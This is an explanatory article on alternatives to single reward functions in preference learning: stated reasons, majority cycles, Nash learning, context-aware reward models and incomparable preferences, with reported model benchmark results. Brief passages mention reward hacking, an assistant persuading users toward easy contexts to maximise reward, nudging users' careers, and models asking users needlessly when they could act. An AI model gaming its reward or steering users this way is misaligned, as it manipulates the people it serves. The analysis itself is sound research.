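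Incomplete reasons can do more damage than we might expect, even when they are true. Take a simplified reward model with one weight each for accuracy, brevity and politeness. We train it on all 28 pairs from the running example, with correct labels, using ReCouPLe's reason loss and equality loss in equal measure. The user gives one true reason for each choice, but there are two ways to pick it:

| Reason the user gives | Accuracy | Brevity | Politeness |
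|---|---|---|---|
| the most valuable advantage of the chosen reply | no finite value | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| the most obvious advantage: brevity if possible, then politeness, then accuracy | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.12 |

In the first row, accuracy's weight keeps growing during training, and the model ranks all eight replies as the user does. In the second row, it ranks every brief reply above every long one, as on the strong reading. This contradicts four of the labels, in which the user chose an accurate, long reply over an inaccurate, brief one. The equality loss causes this by reducing the value of accuracy whenever the user mentions brevity and the chosen reply is also more accurate. Brevity ends up above accuracy however much weight we give the equality loss. Training on the labels alone would have put the features in the right order, because this model receives all three as inputs.

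Stated reasons are therefore most useful when the labels can't separate the features, as with the red and blue boxes. When the labels already separate them, a strict equality loss can make the model worse. Asking annotators for every reason that mattered, or for the most important one, should reduce this risk.

A developer can use edited pairs to check the reasons annotators give. If an annotator says "I chose it because it's brief", the developer can show them the same reply next to a longer version with the same content and tone. Someone who prefers brevity, all else being equal, should choose the original. The developer would need to check only a sample of reasons, and could discard the kinds that often fail. In Hwang and colleagues' cube tests, using a quarter of the reasons gave most of the improvement.

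## Must the result be a single reward function?

Stated reasons and edited pairs can correct a reward model's scores, but a model that assigns one number to each response still can't represent a cycle of preferences or leave two responses unranked.

### When majorities form a cycle

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) worked out when a reward function can reproduce the preferences of a majority. They required only that if more than half of people prefer x to y, then x gets the higher score. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so the result doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. Assuming no exact ties, they proved that such a function exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. We have already seen that no scores fit a cycle. Without one, we can rank the responses from least to most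 preferred and use each response's position, counted from the bottom, as its score.

In this setting, some three of the options in any cycle form a cycle themselves. Suppose majorities prefer x to y, y to z, z to w, and w to x. If a majority prefers z to x, then x, y and z form a cycle. If a majority prefers x to z, then x, z and w form one. So checking triples is enough to detect any cycle, but not when some pairs have never been compared.

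The people involved can all be consistent. Take the three replies from the earlier cycle, where x was the most accurate, y the briefest and z the most polite, and suppose that each user cares about only one quality:

| Share of users | Quality they care about | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | accuracy | x, y, z |
| 40% | brevity | y, z, x |
| 35% | politeness | z, x, y |

Then 60% of users prefer x to y, 65% prefer y to z, and 75% prefer z to x. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that with three groups like these, majority preferences form a cycle whenever each group makes up less than half of the population.

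To see how common cycles might be, Liu and colleagues chose the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and about 6% of the choices produced a cycle. They also proved that if labelers rank n responses at random, the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. We can see why with three labelers, where any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18 (5.6%, the same as for random rankings on three features). If we divide 30 responses into ten separate triples, the chance that none of them is a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰, or 56%, so the chance of a cycle among the 30 is at least 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%.

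Random rankings are unrealistic, because some responses are better than others. Liu and colleagues therefore extended the theorem to the Luce model, in which each response has a weight. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second from the rest in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed limits, a cycle is still almost certain when there are enough responses.

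This is weaker evidence against reward functions than it seems. In the Luce model, the chance that a labeler ranks x above y is x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. A reward function would therefore reproduce every majority preference in a very large population of such labelers. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel decides many close votes by chance. Lasting differences in what people value, as in the table, are a better reason to expect cycles that more labels won't remove.

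### Training a chatbot against an opponent

Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, avoids the reward function. The developer first trains a preference model, which takes two responses and returns the probability that people prefer one to the other. The model estimates this probability separately for each pair, so it can represent cyclic preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as a reason to drop the Bradley–Terry assumption, since keeping it in a case like ours would force the developer to use one person's labels and discard the rest.

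The developer then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here π is the chatbot's policy, meaning how often it produces each response, and π′ is the opponent's. P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium between the two policies.

The next table applies this to x, y and z. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons that the chatbot wins, and comparing a reply with itself counts as 50%.

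| Chatbot's policy | Against x | Against y | Against z | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always x | 50 | 60 | 25 | 25 |
| always y | 40 | 50 | 65 | 40 |
| always z | 75 | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| x 30%, y 50%, z 20% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last row is the equilibrium. To find it, we give each reply a weight equal to the number of points above half in the majority's preference between the other two. Since 65% prefer y to z, which is 15 points above half, x gets a weight of 15. Likewise, y gets 25 and z gets 10.

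Standard reward modelling would follow the Borda ranking, which puts z first with an average win rate of 55%, followed by y at 52.5% and x at 42.5%. A chatbot trained to maximise that reward would always produce z, even though 65% of users prefer y to z and the equilibrium gives z the lowest probability.

Nash learning doesn't always produce a mixture. Liu and colleagues proved that if one response beats every other by a majority, the chatbot will always produce it. In the earlier example of three reply lengths, where the medium reply had the highest reward, Nash learning would always choose the short one, which 60% of users rank first and the other 40% rank last. Such winners become rarer as the number of responses grows, but slowly. With three labelers, a hundred times as many responses makes a winner only about ten times less likely. These results don't account for the penalty that developers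 usually add to keep a chatbot close to its starting point.

A preference model may also need more data than a reward model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares the two in a case where a reward function fits people's preferences perfectly. With K responses, a reward model can use all K − 1 comparisons that involve a response to estimate its score. A preference model with no restrictions has to learn about each pair from that pair's own labels, so the bound on its error is larger by a factor of about √K. Since such errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of labels, the preference model would need roughly K times as many labels for the same guarantee. A neural network can transfer what it learns between similar pairs, so the gap is probably smaller in practice. The paper also argues that the extra flexibility can make reward hacking more likely, where the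 chatbot learns to exploit errors in the model that judges it.

### Settling the context before comparing

A mixture also doesn't depend on who is asking, so a user who cares only about accuracy gets the most accurate reply 30% of the time. If the developer knew what each user wanted, there would be no cycle to resolve, because each group has an ordinary ranking.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide preference modeling into two steps, first choosing a context and then comparing the responses in that context. In one example, a user asks why the sky is blue. One response describes light from the sun, and the other starts with an imagined flashlight. The context "be scientific" favours the first response, and "explain like I'm five" favours the second.

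These are conditional preferences, like the rows of a CP-net. But the conditions in our CP-nets were features of the reply, such as its accuracy. A context instead describes the user or the situation, and the system may have to guess it. A context-specific reward model can also score any reply, while a row of a CP-net compares only replies that match in everything else.

Pitis and colleagues show how the error splits between the two steps. Let Δ be the true difference in utility between two responses and Δ̂ the model's estimate of it. If the true context is c and the model guesses ĉ, then

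error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The left term is the error that would remain if the model knew the context. The right term is the effect of guessing the wrong context. Suppose a five-year-old asks about the sky, and the flashlight response is really 2 points better. If the model knew the reader's age, it would estimate 1.5 points, but it assumes the reader is an adult scientist and estimates −1. The two terms are 0.5 and 2.5, and here they add up to the model's error of 3 points. A wrong guess has no effect if the estimates for both contexts are the same.

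A more detailed context makes the responses easier to compare, but the context itself becomes harder to guess. In the extreme case, the context could be "the preferred response is the one about the flashlight". The comparison would then be trivial, but guessing the context would be as hard as the original problem.

Pitis and colleagues tested the comparison step on over 20,000 examples, created with GPT-4 Turbo, in which a change of context reverses the preference between two responses. A model that ignores the context can get only about half of them right. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 51.0% without the context and 86.7% with a one-sentence criterion. After further training on such examples, it scored 98.5% with a criterion, 96.2% with a description of the user's situation, and 80.3% with a general user profile.

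Guessing the context is harder. On 1,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses from Chatbot Arena, the further-trained model agreed with people 77.2% of the time without a context. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, agreement rose only to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also had the person's choice, agreement reached 90.9%. That figure is too optimistic, since the context could reveal the answer, but it suggests that better guesses would help. A user's past choices can supply some of the missing information. For five invented users, a profile inferred from 32 choices raised accuracy from 52.8% to 76.2%.

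A better reward model may not help much without any context. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models whose scores on a standard benchmark ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%. On subjective everyday questions with no stated criteria, they all scored between 60.0% and 68.7%.

Models don't always follow the context they are given. When Pitis and colleagues told the original 7-billion-parameter model to prefer bad answers, it still agreed with people's ordinary choices on 64.8% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. *Omni-Reward* (2025) found that two older models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were much less accurate when the stated criterion conflicted with the choice they made without one. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gave reward models examples of a user's choices and found that reversing those choices seldom changed the models' predictions.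 The examples did improve accuracy, perhaps because the models picked up cues such as the topics the user asked about rather than the user's preferences.

Chatbots can also apply a preference where it doesn't fit. In one test case from *PairPref* (2026), a user who likes pour-over coffee is somewhere with only a coffee urn, and the chatbot told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Across eight models, answers used the stored preference both where it fitted and where it didn't in 71% to 92% of cases. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) addresses this problem when creating training data. It scores responses with and without a criterion to check whether the criterion matters for the prompt and whether it explains which response in a pair is better.

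### Values without a common scale

Even when the context is clear, a person may be unable to rank two options. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good. A small pay rise in one country would be enough to decide between equally good options, but it probably wouldn't decide this choice.

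Tan and colleagues argue that preferences come from values and reasons, and that some values have no common scale. They cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and suggest modelling a decision in three stages: the person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as they can, and then decides, perhaps from an incomplete ranking. In a narrow task, people are usually willing to make the trade-offs, so a reward function may work well there.

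If an AI system fills such a gap with a number, it may steer people towards one option before they have formed a preference. Tan and colleagues give the example of a system that nudges people into particular careers because it scored those careers higher.

They also argue that context-specific rewards don't solve this problem. Suppose an assistant has a separate reward function for each context and tries to maximise its total reward over many conversations. It would benefit from being in contexts where reward is easy to get, so it might persuade users to ask for easier things. They propose that the assistant rank two outcomes against each other only when both come from the same sequence of contexts. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

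It is easier to record gaps in a person's preferences, where they can't rank two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual practice of forcing annotators to choose, which can make a rational person's answers look irrational. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) accepts "incomparable" as an answer and gives each option several scores instead of one. One option is better than another only if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. If the measures in the running example are accuracy, brevity and politeness, this rule leaves the same nine pairs unranked as the user's three ceteris paribus statements did.

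### Acting without a complete ranking

One objection to leaving responses unranked is that a chatbot still has to send one, so it needs a rule for choosing between them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise argues that a system that always gives the same response has to break a preference cycle somewhere.

A chatbot needs some rule for choosing between two responses when the preference data doesn't rank them, but that rule doesn't have to be part of the reward function. The chatbot can choose at random, use a default, or ask the user, and the developer can still record that the preference is missing. If the developer stores an arbitrary choice as a difference in reward, training will push the chatbot towards one response as though people preferred it.

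Another objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone can't rank staying at home against emigrating, and they have an offer to stay with a $1,000 bonus. They swap it for the chance to emigrate, then swap that for staying without the bonus. They have lost $1,000, although neither swap gave them something they considered worse than what they had. Tan and colleagues cite Thornley and Petersen's reply that the person should never accept an option worse than one they have already turned down. This rule prevents the second swap, and following it requires remembering past offers rather than having a complete ranking.

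Often a gap doesn't affect the decision. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognise this. Under its rule, a system should act if at least one option is acceptable under every ranking that fits the available information. If each of those rankings has an acceptable option but no option is acceptable under all of them, the system should ask. If no option meets the requirements, it should propose relaxing one of them.

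In one of their examples, four people are choosing between apartments 1 to 4, and want the apartment whose lowest position in anyone's ranking is as high as possible:

| Resident | Ranking of apartments |
|---|---|
| R1 | 4, 3, 1, 2 |
| R2 | 4, 2, 1, 3 |
| R3 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| R4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |

Apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third and each of the others is last for someone. If we don't know whether R1 prefers apartment 1 or 3, the system should act, because apartment 1 wins either way. But if we don't know whether R1 prefers apartment 1 or 2, the system should ask, because a preference for apartment 2 would put apartment 1 last on R1's list and make apartment 2 the winner.

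On 4,320 tasks of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted, as were 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551 errors. When a missing preference mattered, GPT-6 Astra asked about it in 704 of 720 cases. So these models usually recognise a gap that matters, but they also intervene when they don't need to.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In another test, Li and colleagues matched pairs of tasks on superficial features so the models couldn't use them as clues. GPT-6 Astra got both tasks right in only 43.9% of the pairs about missing preferences. When the prompt also specified exactly what each kind of answer should contain, the model got both right in 97.8%. In all these tests, the prompt gave the model the option of asking, so the results don't show how often a model would notice a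 gap without being prompted.

Earlier models more often filled in preferences that the stated comparisons left open. Hosseini and colleagues asked models whether a person preferred one item to another when the person's stated comparisons might not connect the two. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give an answer even when no chain of comparisons linked the items. Sometimes they counted how many items each had beaten, much like the conventions for turning a graph into scores. GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake, stopping its search too early and calling items incomparable when a chain did link them. When the researchers added the option "not enough information", Gemini recognised more of the gaps, but Claude began to choose it even when the comparisons determined the answer. Letting models write code didn't help on comparisons of bundles, because they built their assumptions into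 the program.

### What each approach preserves

| Approach | Cycles | Gaps | Context | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one reward function | lost | lost | averaged, unless the prompt states it | easiest, because each label helps to score a response against all others |
| preference model with Nash learning | kept in the model, then turned into a mixture | hidden, because 50% can mean a gap, a tie or divided opinion | averaged, unless the prompt states it | may need many more labels, and an opponent to train against |
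| context-specific reward function | kept only if they come from differences in context | lost within each context | kept | needs examples with contexts, and a way to guess the context |
| several scores per response | lost | kept | kept only if the scores also depend on it | needs "can't compare" as an answer, and a rule for choosing |

A developer can combine these approaches, for example by giving a preference model the context as an input, but which one to try first depends on why a single reward function fails. With x, y and z, it fails because users want different things. A chatbot that always replies with y gives 40% of users their favourite reply, and the Nash mixture gives users their favourite only 34.5% of the time. A chatbot can give every user their favourite, but it must first ask whether accuracy, brevity or politeness matters most to them.
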